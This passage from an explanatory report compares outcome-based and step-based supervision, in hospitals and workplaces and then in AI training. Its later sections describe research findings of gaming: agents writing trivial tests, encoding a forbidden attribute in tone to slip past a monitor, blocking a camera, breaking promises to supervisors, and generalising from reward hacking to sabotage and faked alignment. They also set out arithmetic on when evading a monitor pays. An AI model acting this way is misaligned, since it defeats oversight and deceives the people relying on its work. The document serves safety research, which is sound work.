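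These were small before-and-after comparisons, and other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. Friedberg and colleagues (2009) used national records of emergency visits for respiratory symptoms and found no increase in pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use, so the problem may not have been widespread. The authorities later extended the limit to six hours. The measure could go wrong without anyone lying, because doctors gave a recommended treatment promptly but some gave it to the wrong patients.

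### Injury bonuses and safety checklists

Employers who want a safer workplace sometimes pay bonuses for having few injuries. The construction company Shaw Group earned such bonuses for work at nuclear plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public utility. Between 2004 and 2006, one of its safety managers concealed or misclassified more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments. This helped the company collect over $2.5 million. A federal court sentenced the manager to six and a half years in prison in 2013.

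Less dramatic pressure may be common. In a US Government Accountability Office survey published in 2009, about two-thirds of occupational health practitioners said they had seen workers who feared punishment for reporting an injury. More than a third had felt pressure to give inadequate treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded. These answers cover pressure of every kind, so they don't show how much of it came from bonuses.

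Safety checklists focus on procedure. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist from the World Health Organization. Staff used the list to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The benefit depends on staff making the checks, but a completed form does not prove that they did. Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed that staff completed the checklist every time. On average, the teams carried out about four of the 13 checks due before the first incision, and no team carried out all of them.

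Box-ticking of this kind might explain a disappointing result from Ontario, where hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. They reported almost perfect compliance. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals and found that the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. But Ontario's death rate was already less than half the starting rate in the eight hospitals, so even careful use of the checklist had less room to lower it.

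### Why exposed cases can't give rates

Counts of scandals are poor evidence that people game results more often than procedures. Cases become public because a prosecutor, journalist or researcher had a reason to look, and some kinds of gaming are much easier to find than others. A medical record can reveal a concealed broken bone, but a safety form that someone ticked without thinking looks the same as one that someone completed with care.

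If 100 organisations game their results and another 100 game their procedures, but investigators expose 20 of the first group and two of the second, the public will hear of ten times as many cases of gamed results, although the two kinds are equally common. Jacob and Levitt came closer to a true rate because they searched the records of a whole school system instead of starting from known cheats. Their estimate is still a minimum for one city, and it covers only cheating that leaves odd patterns in the test answers.

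Studies of organisations in general avoid this bias towards scandal and give a more favourable view of supervision. *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes* (Sihag and Rijsdijk, 2019) is a meta-analysis of more than a hundred samples. It distinguishes output control (setting and judging results), behaviour control (prescribing and monitoring how people work) and clan control (relying on shared values, as Ouchi recommended for research laboratories). All three were associated with better performance. They also seemed to complement each other, which fits the prediction that measures with different weaknesses work better together.

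These correlations don't show that the controls caused the better performance. Good management may produce clear targets, attentive supervisors and a strong culture, and also improve performance in other ways. Managers also tend to choose controls that suit the work, so behaviour control could look useful in the factories that adopted it and still do harm in a laboratory that had good reason to avoid it. Gaming also inflates performance figures that people report about themselves. In the word task, students with a paid goal claimed success in 33 per cent of rounds but achieved it in 24 per cent, so their reports would have made output control look more effective than it was.

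People usually game outcomes by producing a false result, such as an altered answer sheet, or a narrow one, such as a low death rate among carefully chosen patients. An independent check can expose a false result, as the retests did in Chicago, but exposing a narrow one takes a broader measure, such as following every heart attack patient. People game process by carrying out activity that no longer serves its purpose. Auditing the records doesn't help much because they may be accurate. The observers in the operating theatres found the missing checks only because they knew what each check was for and were there to watch.

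## AI training experiments on step feedback and final results

Observers who know the purpose of every check, like those in the operating theatres, are expensive. The first AI researchers to compare step feedback with final results still paid people to mark each line of a model's mathematics. Most later researchers have instead used another model's judgement or an estimate of how likely each step is to lead to success. These later experiments show whether step scores help AI systems learn, but show much less about supervision by people.

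### People marking mathematics

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using school word problems. They counted both wrong final answers and right answers reached through faulty reasoning, such as when two mistakes cancel out.

Both kinds of feedback led to similar final accuracy. In one comparison, a model rewarded only for right answers and a model trained to imitate complete human solutions each got a little under a quarter of the problems wrong. But among solutions with right answers, about 20 per cent of the first model's had faulty reasoning, compared with about 11 per cent of the second's.

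Uesato and colleagues also reduced faulty reasoning by training with reward models that had learned only to predict whether a final answer would be right. The reward models' scores agreed well with people's judgements of the steps. The researchers suspected that checking the steps is easier for a model than working out the answer itself.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a clearer advantage for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper behind the company's announcement on process supervision. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition-style problems. One reward model learned from these labels, and another from whether final answers were right. A separate model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and for each problem, each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

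| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on people's step labels | 78.2% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% |

This experiment tested how well each judge chose among finished solutions. It did not use either judge's scores as rewards for reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. A judge that chooses well may still be a poor source of rewards, because a model in training can exploit the judge's mistakes.

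The two reward models had also learned from different sets of solutions. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues removed that difference by having their best step-trained model label the same solutions both by step and by outcome. Step labels still worked better, but in that experiment they came from a model.

### Why DeepSeek trained on answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which showed that a model could improve substantially when rewarded for verified answers. DeepSeek rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, for mathematics answers that matched a key, code that passed tests, and responses in the correct format. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

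DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Labels from models were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps.
- A model in training learns to exploit a learned judge, and retraining the judge takes more computing power and complicates the work.

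DeepSeek still thought process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers, which fits Lightman's result. But it published no controlled comparison of the two training signals. Its decision is good evidence about cost and convenience but weaker evidence about which signal trains models better.

Most systems that train on checkable answers use no learned reward model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *ARBOR* (2026) describes rewarding only the final result as the dominant approach for search agents, which look up information over many steps before answering a question.

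### When every attempt gets the same score

DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is now common in this research. The model attempts each problem several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes everything the model did in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts pass the tests, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

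For a success rate of *p* and *G* attempts, the chance that every attempt gets the same result is

*p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all eight attempts fail is under 1 per cent when *p* is 0.5 but about 66 per cent when *p* is 0.05. Outcome rewards are therefore least informative on hard problems. *VeriGate* reports that a small model failed every attempt on 46 per cent of the problems in one mathematics set and 83 per cent in a harder set. After one pass through the training problems, the figures were still 40 and 78 per cent.

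*VeriGate* uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. If some attempts pass and others don't, it uses only the verifier's results. It limits the step scores this way because they were much less reliable on hard problems, where many correct solutions scored badly. The scores come from reward models whose labels were produced by other models, partly by continuing a solution and counting right answers. *VeriGate* reports gains in average accuracy of about 20 per cent for a small model and 12 per cent for a larger one.

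### A step judge for data analysis

Steps are also hard to judge when an agent analyses data, because a step can run without an error message and still be wrong. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported drawing a 5.5 km risk zone on a map of deforestation. The code ran and saved the map, but the zone wasn't on it. Existing process reward models missed errors like this. They also gave low scores to harmless exploration, such as guessing the name of a data column, getting an error and looking up the right name.

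Qiu and colleagues therefore built DataPRM, a judge model that can run its own code to check the agent's work. It gives a sound step 1 point, a mistake the agent can correct 0.5, and a mistake that ruins the analysis 0. DataPRM was trained on more than 7,000 examples produced by other models. People reviewed the categories of error and spot-checked 100 of the labels, agreeing with 86.

For reinforcement learning, the agent's reward was

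reward = 0.5 × final result + 0.5 × average step score

Qiu and colleagues trained an agent on both step scores and final results. The agent reached 78.73 per cent on DABench and 64.84 per cent on TableBench, two sets of data-analysis questions, and beat an agent trained only on final results. They did not compare it with one trained only on step scores.

Outcome-only training also narrowed the agent's choices. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and zero when it always picks the same one. After 200 updates with outcome rewards alone, entropy had fallen to about 0.12 and the reward had stopped rising. When training included step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising.

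When a model is choosing between two words, an entropy of 0.18, measured with natural logarithms, means that it picks the less likely word about 4.4 per cent of the time, and 0.12 means about 2.6 per cent. The difference adds up over a long analysis, and an agent that rarely tries alternatives has few chances to discover a better method. The agent trained with step scores also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in three attempts, while the outcome-only agent did not.

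DataPRM more likely helped by separating attempts with the same result than by identifying the good steps in each attempt. The formula averages the step scores, and the training then gives every step in the attempt the same credit. Suppose two analyses both fail, one with step scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other with 1, 0, 0 and 0. Both receive zero under outcome rewards, but under the mixture they receive about 0.31 and 0.13. Qiu and colleagues used only four attempts per task, so an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time would get four identical results on about 41 per cent of tasks.

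DataPRM's scores also depend on results. Its input includes what happened when the agent ran its code, and the final result replaces its score for the last step whenever the two disagree.

The experiment gives some support to the prediction that supervising method works best when the supervisor knows the work. Qiu and colleagues also used different judges to choose the best of 16 finished analyses. A mathematics judge 18 times DataPRM's size chose a correct analysis for 29.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38.0 per cent for taking the most common answer and 40.9 per cent for DataPRM. The mathematics judge did worse with more analyses to choose from, because it had more chances to pick a bad one.

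### Judges trained only on verdicts

Models can also learn to judge steps through outcome training, as Uesato and colleagues had noticed. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to judge mathematics solutions. Each model wrote out its reasoning, marked every step as sound or unsound, and decided whether the final answer was right. It earned a reward only if that last decision was correct, and it received no feedback on its step marks.

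The models still became much better at marking steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first faulty step in a solution, the best model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on 3,200 solutions. The written reasoning seems to be essential. Another model gained 13.9 points with it, but a version that gave only the marks and the verdict gained 0.7.

Fan and colleagues explain this with a bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about which steps are sound:

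information about the steps ≥ *U* − *E* − *L*

*U* is the model's uncertainty about the final verdict before it reasons, *E* is the uncertainty implied by its remaining error rate, and *L* is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain for someone who knew exactly which steps were sound. Suppose the verdict is initially equally likely to go either way, so *U* is 1 bit, and the trained model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so *E* is about 0.47 bits. In mathematics, sound steps nearly always lead to a right answer, so *L* might be 0.1 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If *L* is 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

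Agent tasks are closer to the second case. An agent can take only sensible steps and still fail because it never looked in the right place. On a test of finding the first error in an agent's work, training raised the three models' average accuracy by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, but all three remained below 50 per cent. One of them got worse at finding errors in attempts to answer questions from several documents. In mathematics, a different model's verdicts kept improving while its marks for the steps got worse, probably because it had found a shortcut to the verdict.

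This experiment trained judges, so it doesn't show that an agent would learn more from their scores. But it weakens the case for paying people to label every step in mathematics. For agents, human judgement may still add something that final results don't.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get step scores from an agent's own training. They compare how likely an action is before and after reinforcement learning:

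step score = β × log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

Here β is a positive constant. If training raises the probability of opening the right file from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is about 1.1β. If it lowers the probability of deleting that file from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is about −0.7β. In theory, the score shows how much better an action is than the average action at that point, as judged by the reward used in training, including that reward's faults. In practice, it ranked finished attempts better than several reward models built for the purpose.

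### Facts that go with success

For search agents, researchers have estimated the value of a step from how often similar steps lead to right answers. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) does this with an agent called FactAgent, which searches, writes down useful facts and then answers. After several attempts at a question, a program groups facts that mean the same thing and gives each group a value:

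value of a fact = (*S* + 0.5) ÷ (*N* + 1) − share of all attempts that succeeded

*N* is the number of attempts in which the fact appeared, and *S* is how many of those succeeded. The added 0.5 and 1 stop a single lucky attempt from counting too much. Suppose the question is where the director of a film was born, and four of eight attempts get it right. The director's name appears in all four successes and nowhere else, so it is worth 4.5 ÷ 5 − 0.5, or +0.4. A fact about a different film with the same title appears in three attempts, all failures, so it is worth 0.5 ÷ 4 − 0.5, or about −0.38.

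FactAgent gets a step reward when it writes down a new fact, and the search that found the fact gets a fifth of that reward. Repeated facts get no reward. The method is based on potential-based shaping, which in its standard form is guaranteed not to change which behaviour is best. However, FactAgent's training credits each step with only its own shaping reward, without adding those from later steps, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

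Across seven question sets, FactAgent answered an average of 51.2 per cent of questions correctly with step rewards and 40.5 per cent without them. The gain was larger on questions that combine several facts (from 31.4 to 45.8 per cent) than on questions that need only one (from 47.5 to 55.5 per cent). During training, the agent with step rewards also wrote down a growing share of the relevant facts, while the outcome-only agent showed no clear improvement.

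The benefit of step rewards is probably smaller than the gap of almost 11 points. Other search agents of the same size, trained on final answers but without the fact-writing routine, scored 43.2 and 48.0 per cent. FactAgent's routine seems hard to learn from final answers alone, so the version without step rewards is an unusually weak baseline. FactAgent beat the better of the other two agents by 3.2 points, although that agent could search the web with Google while FactAgent used a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

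These step scores come from estimates of final success, and no person or model judged whether a search was sensible. A fact can earn credit just because it tends to appear in successful attempts, much as the forecasting tournament rewarded habits that had been associated with accuracy. FactAgent has two protections that the forecasters scored on process lacked. It still gets a reward for the right answer, and the program recalculates each fact's value as the agent changes.

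### Dividing up a verified reward

Some researchers use a verifier to judge whether an attempt was good, and use information about the steps only to divide the credit among them. In *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026) multiply the attempt's advantage by a positive weight for each step, and the weights average 1. For example, if a successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and its four steps have weights of 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7, the steps' advantages are about 2.25, 1.90, 1.56 and 1.21, which still average 1.73.

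The program sets the weights without any human marking. A separate model extracts advice from other successful attempts at the same task, and the program then checks how much that advice raises the agent's probability of taking each action. Steps that the advice makes more likely get more of the credit in a success and less of the blame in a failure.

On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Yang and colleagues report 86.3 per cent success for a small model, compared with 74.2 per cent when every step gets equal credit. In a related comparison, the agent scored 28.1 per cent when trained only to match its own advice-guided choices, 81.7 per cent when that training was added to the outcome reward, and 87.9 per cent when the credit was redistributed. The ordering is plausible, but the numbers may be unreliable because the paper leaves two settings blank, gives different scores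 for what appears to be the same experiment, and repeats a long run of one competing method's scores for two models.

Researchers have proposed several other versions for search agents. *STAMP* (2026) traces verified evidence back to the search that first found it and gives that search more credit, leaving the attempt's total reward unchanged. *EG-GRPO* (2026) also bases step credit on evidence and uses no human labels or extra reward model. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) obtains step weights by having the model learn from its own outputs. One reason to avoid human labels, according to *STAMP*, is that most intermediate actions on the open web have no agreed right answer and the pages keep changing.

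Redistribution limits the damage from a bad step score, because the score can't make a failed attempt count as a good one. But like potential-based shaping, redistribution can't correct a bad test, so every step that led to the 1 March booking would still get positive credit.

### Checking the records an agent leaves

An outcome check can be much stricter than matching a single right answer. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test of agents in office work such as hotel bookings and insurance. After each attempt, a program inspects the database records. It accepts any valid route to the right result but rejects wrong, missing or extra changes. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after a series of valid actions, so a reviewer who checked only whether each action was allowed would have passed them.

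In *ThinkingBox* (2026), Tuhin Kundu and Mirco Milletari of Microsoft used the same check as a training reward. In one task, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. Before training, the agent made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 rounds of training on other tasks, it left the booking unchanged in all 20.

| Result on 507 tasks | Before training | After training |
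|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts | 453 | 446 |

The average and the last row come from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean developers' summary of the project. The figure in the middle row nearly triples partly because that measure is so strict. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of 20 successes in a row, while an agent with a 97 per cent success rate has a 54 per cent chance.

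The last row suggests that training made the agent more consistent at tasks it could already do but didn't enable it to do new ones. The drop of seven tasks may be chance, but we would also expect it if outcome rewards narrow an agent's choices, as they did in the data-analysis experiment.

The agent learned to follow a rule about method without step scores. This was possible because breaking the approval rule leaves a mark in the database, which the outcome check can detect. An agent that read a customer's private file for no reason might leave every record correct and go unpenalised. The training conditions were also favourable. The developers selected 187 tasks on which the untrained agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, which avoids the problem of identical results, and according to the project's notes, the test tasks were new examples of similar work. The experiment shows that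 a good outcome check can be enough, but it did not include an agent trained on step scores, so it can't establish which method is better.

### Who judges the steps

The experiments differ in what produced the step scores, and that limits what each can show about supervision by people.

| Study | Source of the step scores | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | People, or a model trained on final answers | Training and choosing answers |
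| Lightman and colleagues | A model trained on people's labels | Choosing answers |
| *VeriGate* | A model trained on other models' labels | Training, when every attempt fails |
| Qiu and colleagues | A model trained mostly on other models' labels | Half of the training reward |
| Fan and colleagues | A model rewarded for correct verdicts | Finding errors and choosing answers |
| *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* | Estimated final success | Training, with the outcome reward |
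| Yang and colleagues | Models and earlier successes | Dividing the outcome reward |
| *ThinkingBox* | None | Training on the final records |

Only the two oldest studies relied on people's judgement of steps, and both concerned mathematics. None of the newer studies tests whether an agent learns better from a person who reads its work, partly because of the scale involved. In a December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) cites a model whose reinforcement learning involved more than 100 million attempts. At ten steps per attempt, people would have to mark a billion steps, over a thousand times as many as Lightman's team collected.

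People's judgement matters most for work that no program can check, such as a legal memo. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (October 2026) reported reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind in finance, law, consulting and operations. The company argues that a reward for open-ended work has to suit each task, because quality often depends on judgement and taste. Training raised the model's scores on six sets of professional tasks by an average of 4.1 points. This compares the model only with itself before training, so it doesn't show whether marking each step of a memo would have taught the model more than grading the finished document.

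## Gaming by AI systems under outcome and step rewards

An agent in training can learn to raise its grade without improving its work, whether a developer grades every step of a memo or only the finished document. Google DeepMind (2020) gives an example of gaming under each kind of grading. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent gamed a reward for progress by speeding around a marina collecting green blocks instead of finishing the course. In a Lego-stacking task, an agent could game a measure of the result. It was rewarded for lifting the bottom face of a red block, which was meant to show that the block sat on top of another, but it could earn the reward by flipping the block over. Language models have since gamed both kinds of reward in more elaborate ways.

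### Agents that never finish

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a small language model to edit film trailers. The tasks followed the order of a human editor's work, from choosing and arranging shots to trimming them and then adding sound and transitions. The model could inspect frames, listen to audio and run commands before submitting anything. The researchers trained it on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

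One version of the agent learned only from a score for the submitted work. In two others, a second model also judged every turn, and the credit for a turn was

credit = outcome advantage + λ × step advantage

The outcome advantage is the one used in GRPO. The step advantage compares the turn's score with scores at the same point in other attempts at the task. One version kept the weight λ at 0.5 throughout, while the other kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten and left it there for the last 20.

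| Training | Average score, all tasks | Score for sound and transitions | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome score only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Step score at a fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Step score faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, and in 44.1 per cent of runs it used up its budget before finishing. Late in training, its step reward was still rising while its outcome reward fell.

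This can happen even when every step looks reasonable. Checking another frame before making a cut is good practice, so a judge of individual steps will tend to approve it, but the extra checks can use up the agent's turns. Hospitals under the four-hour rule had a similar problem, since prompt antibiotics are good practice only for patients who have pneumonia. A web agent rewarded for each form field it completes could likewise keep filling in fields and never submit the form.

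Fading out the step reward fixed most of the problem, though the agent still ran out of budget about 20 times as often as the one trained on outcomes alone. Its higher score came almost entirely from the sound and transitions tasks. On the other three kinds of task, the two agents averaged 0.568 and 0.559.

Credit assignment may explain the difference. The judge marked 36 per cent of the untrained model's turns in the sound and transitions tasks as bad and 17 per cent as good. In the other tasks, it marked no more than 12 per cent as bad and at least 43 per cent as good. An outcome score gives every turn in a run the same credit, which is a bigger problem when good and bad turns are mixed together.

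The researchers decided when to fade out the step reward after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. A developer with a new task would have to guess when to do this or go through a failed run first. But a fixed weight doesn't always fail. The data-analysis agent trained with DataPRM kept improving with step scores as half of its reward.

Another option is to keep the step reward but make it depend on the result. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When an agent games a reward made of several parts, Verma advises gating it on correctness, so that good habits earn credit only to the extent that the answer is right. A video-editing agent that never submitted anything would then earn nothing for its inspections. Verma also found that a search agent spammed tool calls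 when it had no reward for its behaviour, so step rewards aren't the only cause of over-persistence.

### How MONA works

Both remedies rely on a sound outcome measure. If the agent can game the outcome measure, giving it more weight makes matters worse. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", for that situation. At each step, training works as follows:

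1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer forecasts how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. The agent's reward for the action is any immediate reward plus that forecast.
4. The update uses only this reward, so later results can't change the credit for the action.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, but MONA favours the action with the highest

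*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer thinks each part of the plan is a good idea.

Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9. The program then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Without discounting, the totals are 1.5 and 1.9, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the program's score doesn't affect the credit for the tests, which is 0.9 either way. MONA doesn't penalise trivial tests, but it gives the agent no incentive to learn to write them, even if the overseer would never have noticed.

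### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with a version of Google's Gemini model. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA agent received less measured reward but wrote better programs. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the model could already program well and the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

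In a second experiment, an agent reviewed loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

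The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt, then used the tone to decide. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced the agent's performance. The MONA agent performed about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor didn't teach the agent to hide what it was doing. The researchers rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training began.

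The third experiment used a grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in, but the agent could score twice by pushing a box in front of the camera. Each box was worth 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01, so with a limit of 50 moves, scoring twice always earned a higher total than scoring once. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent didn't.

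The overseer in the grid experiment had an unusual advantage, because its forecasts came from a policy that already behaved as intended. When the researchers added errors to the forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, and looking further ahead made camera-blocking more likely. Even with large errors, the researchers could still find a planning horizon that gave good performance without gaming.

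### Where MONA fails

The protection works only if the overseer's forecast doesn't depend on results. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewrite by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, then checking whether the decision was right. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy could detect the signal. The step scores in *Math-Shepherd* have the same weakness, since they also come from having a model finish the solution and checking its answer.

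MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as special-casing the tests or giving an answer that flatters the overseer's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step the largest piece of work they can judge accurately.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent will miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that expert players at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo that move, because an overseer would have rated it poorly and the eventual win could not have increased the reward for it.

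For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They suggested better monitoring instead, but warned against using the monitor's output as a training signal. If an agent that earns money by sending malicious software is trained against a scanner, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Similarly, rewarding a model for how its visible reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative.

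In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. Heath first checked the released data for a neural-network version of the grid experiment, where the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of games and the MONA agent never did. Heath then trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to camera-blocking, and used the difference between the two predictions as the reward.

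The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the ideal overseer. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents had trained for about a million. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has had little chance to discover that it can block the camera, so this result is almost no evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe. It does show that the original agents' success depended heavily on the ideal overseer.

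### Learning what the grader wants

Training on final results may teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever the user asked for, which is broader than learning a particular trick. AI safety researchers call this reward-seeking, and it is different from reward hacking. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that the boat in Coast Runners gamed its reward without having any concept of a reward. Conversely, a model might seek reward without gaming anything if it noticed that it could hard-code the answers to some tests, but solved the problem properly because it concluded that a grader would catch the hard-coding.

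Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high grade will usually act the same way as one that tries to help the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing models' beliefs about their graders.

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards a certain style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. The measure is

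grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

If the first copy uses the style 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 60 percentage points, which means the model follows the grader's preference. A negative gap would mean it follows users' preferences instead. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

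Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run aimed only at capabilities. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law.

In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

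| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that the late version was also much more sensitive to the grader in a task where it could falsify reports to regulators.

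These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The documents may also have had side effects. Both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they repeatedly mentioned honesty.

More importantly for comparing outcome and process supervision, the study did not include a model trained on step scores. Such a model might learn to focus just as closely on its step judge. The experiment shows that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but not that scoring final results causes that growth.

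The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In a narrow set of tasks, a few fixed habits can earn high rewards, but across thousands of different tasks, working out what the grader rewards is useful every time. Adding more kinds of task is a standard remedy when a model has learned the wrong lesson from training, but if this is right, it won't necessarily remove reward-seeking.

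### When breaking a rule pays

A developer can also penalise an agent for breaking rules on the way to a result. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses what happens when the monitor enforcing those rules is imperfect. A July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, prompted the paper.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 point. An agent that follows the rules finishes 40 per cent of the time, and one that breaks them finishes 90 per cent of the time. A monitor catches 20 per cent of violations and deducts 2 points for each one it catches. Following the rules earns 0.4 points on average and breaking them earns 0.9 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.5, so training will favour breaking them.

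If the monitor catches 30 per cent of violations, breaking the rules earns only 0.3, and training favours following them. But the agent also gains by learning to avoid detection. If it cuts the detection rate to 10 per cent, breaking the rules earns 0.7. More training can therefore make an agent less safe. Baum expects that better monitoring will not end this contest between agents and monitors.

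Separate safety training may not solve this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to follow the rules only in the safety exercises. Baum's argument is about what rewards favour and doesn't establish how often models learn such a strategy. The o3 results make it more plausible that models could learn one, since the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted.

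### How learned gaming spreads

Gaming in one kind of task can also lead to worse behaviour in others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They taught it ways to cheat, through invented documents or instructions, and then trained it in some of the environments Anthropic uses to train its own models. The model learned to cheat in those environments, and it also began to do things the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, attempting sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims.

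Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating.

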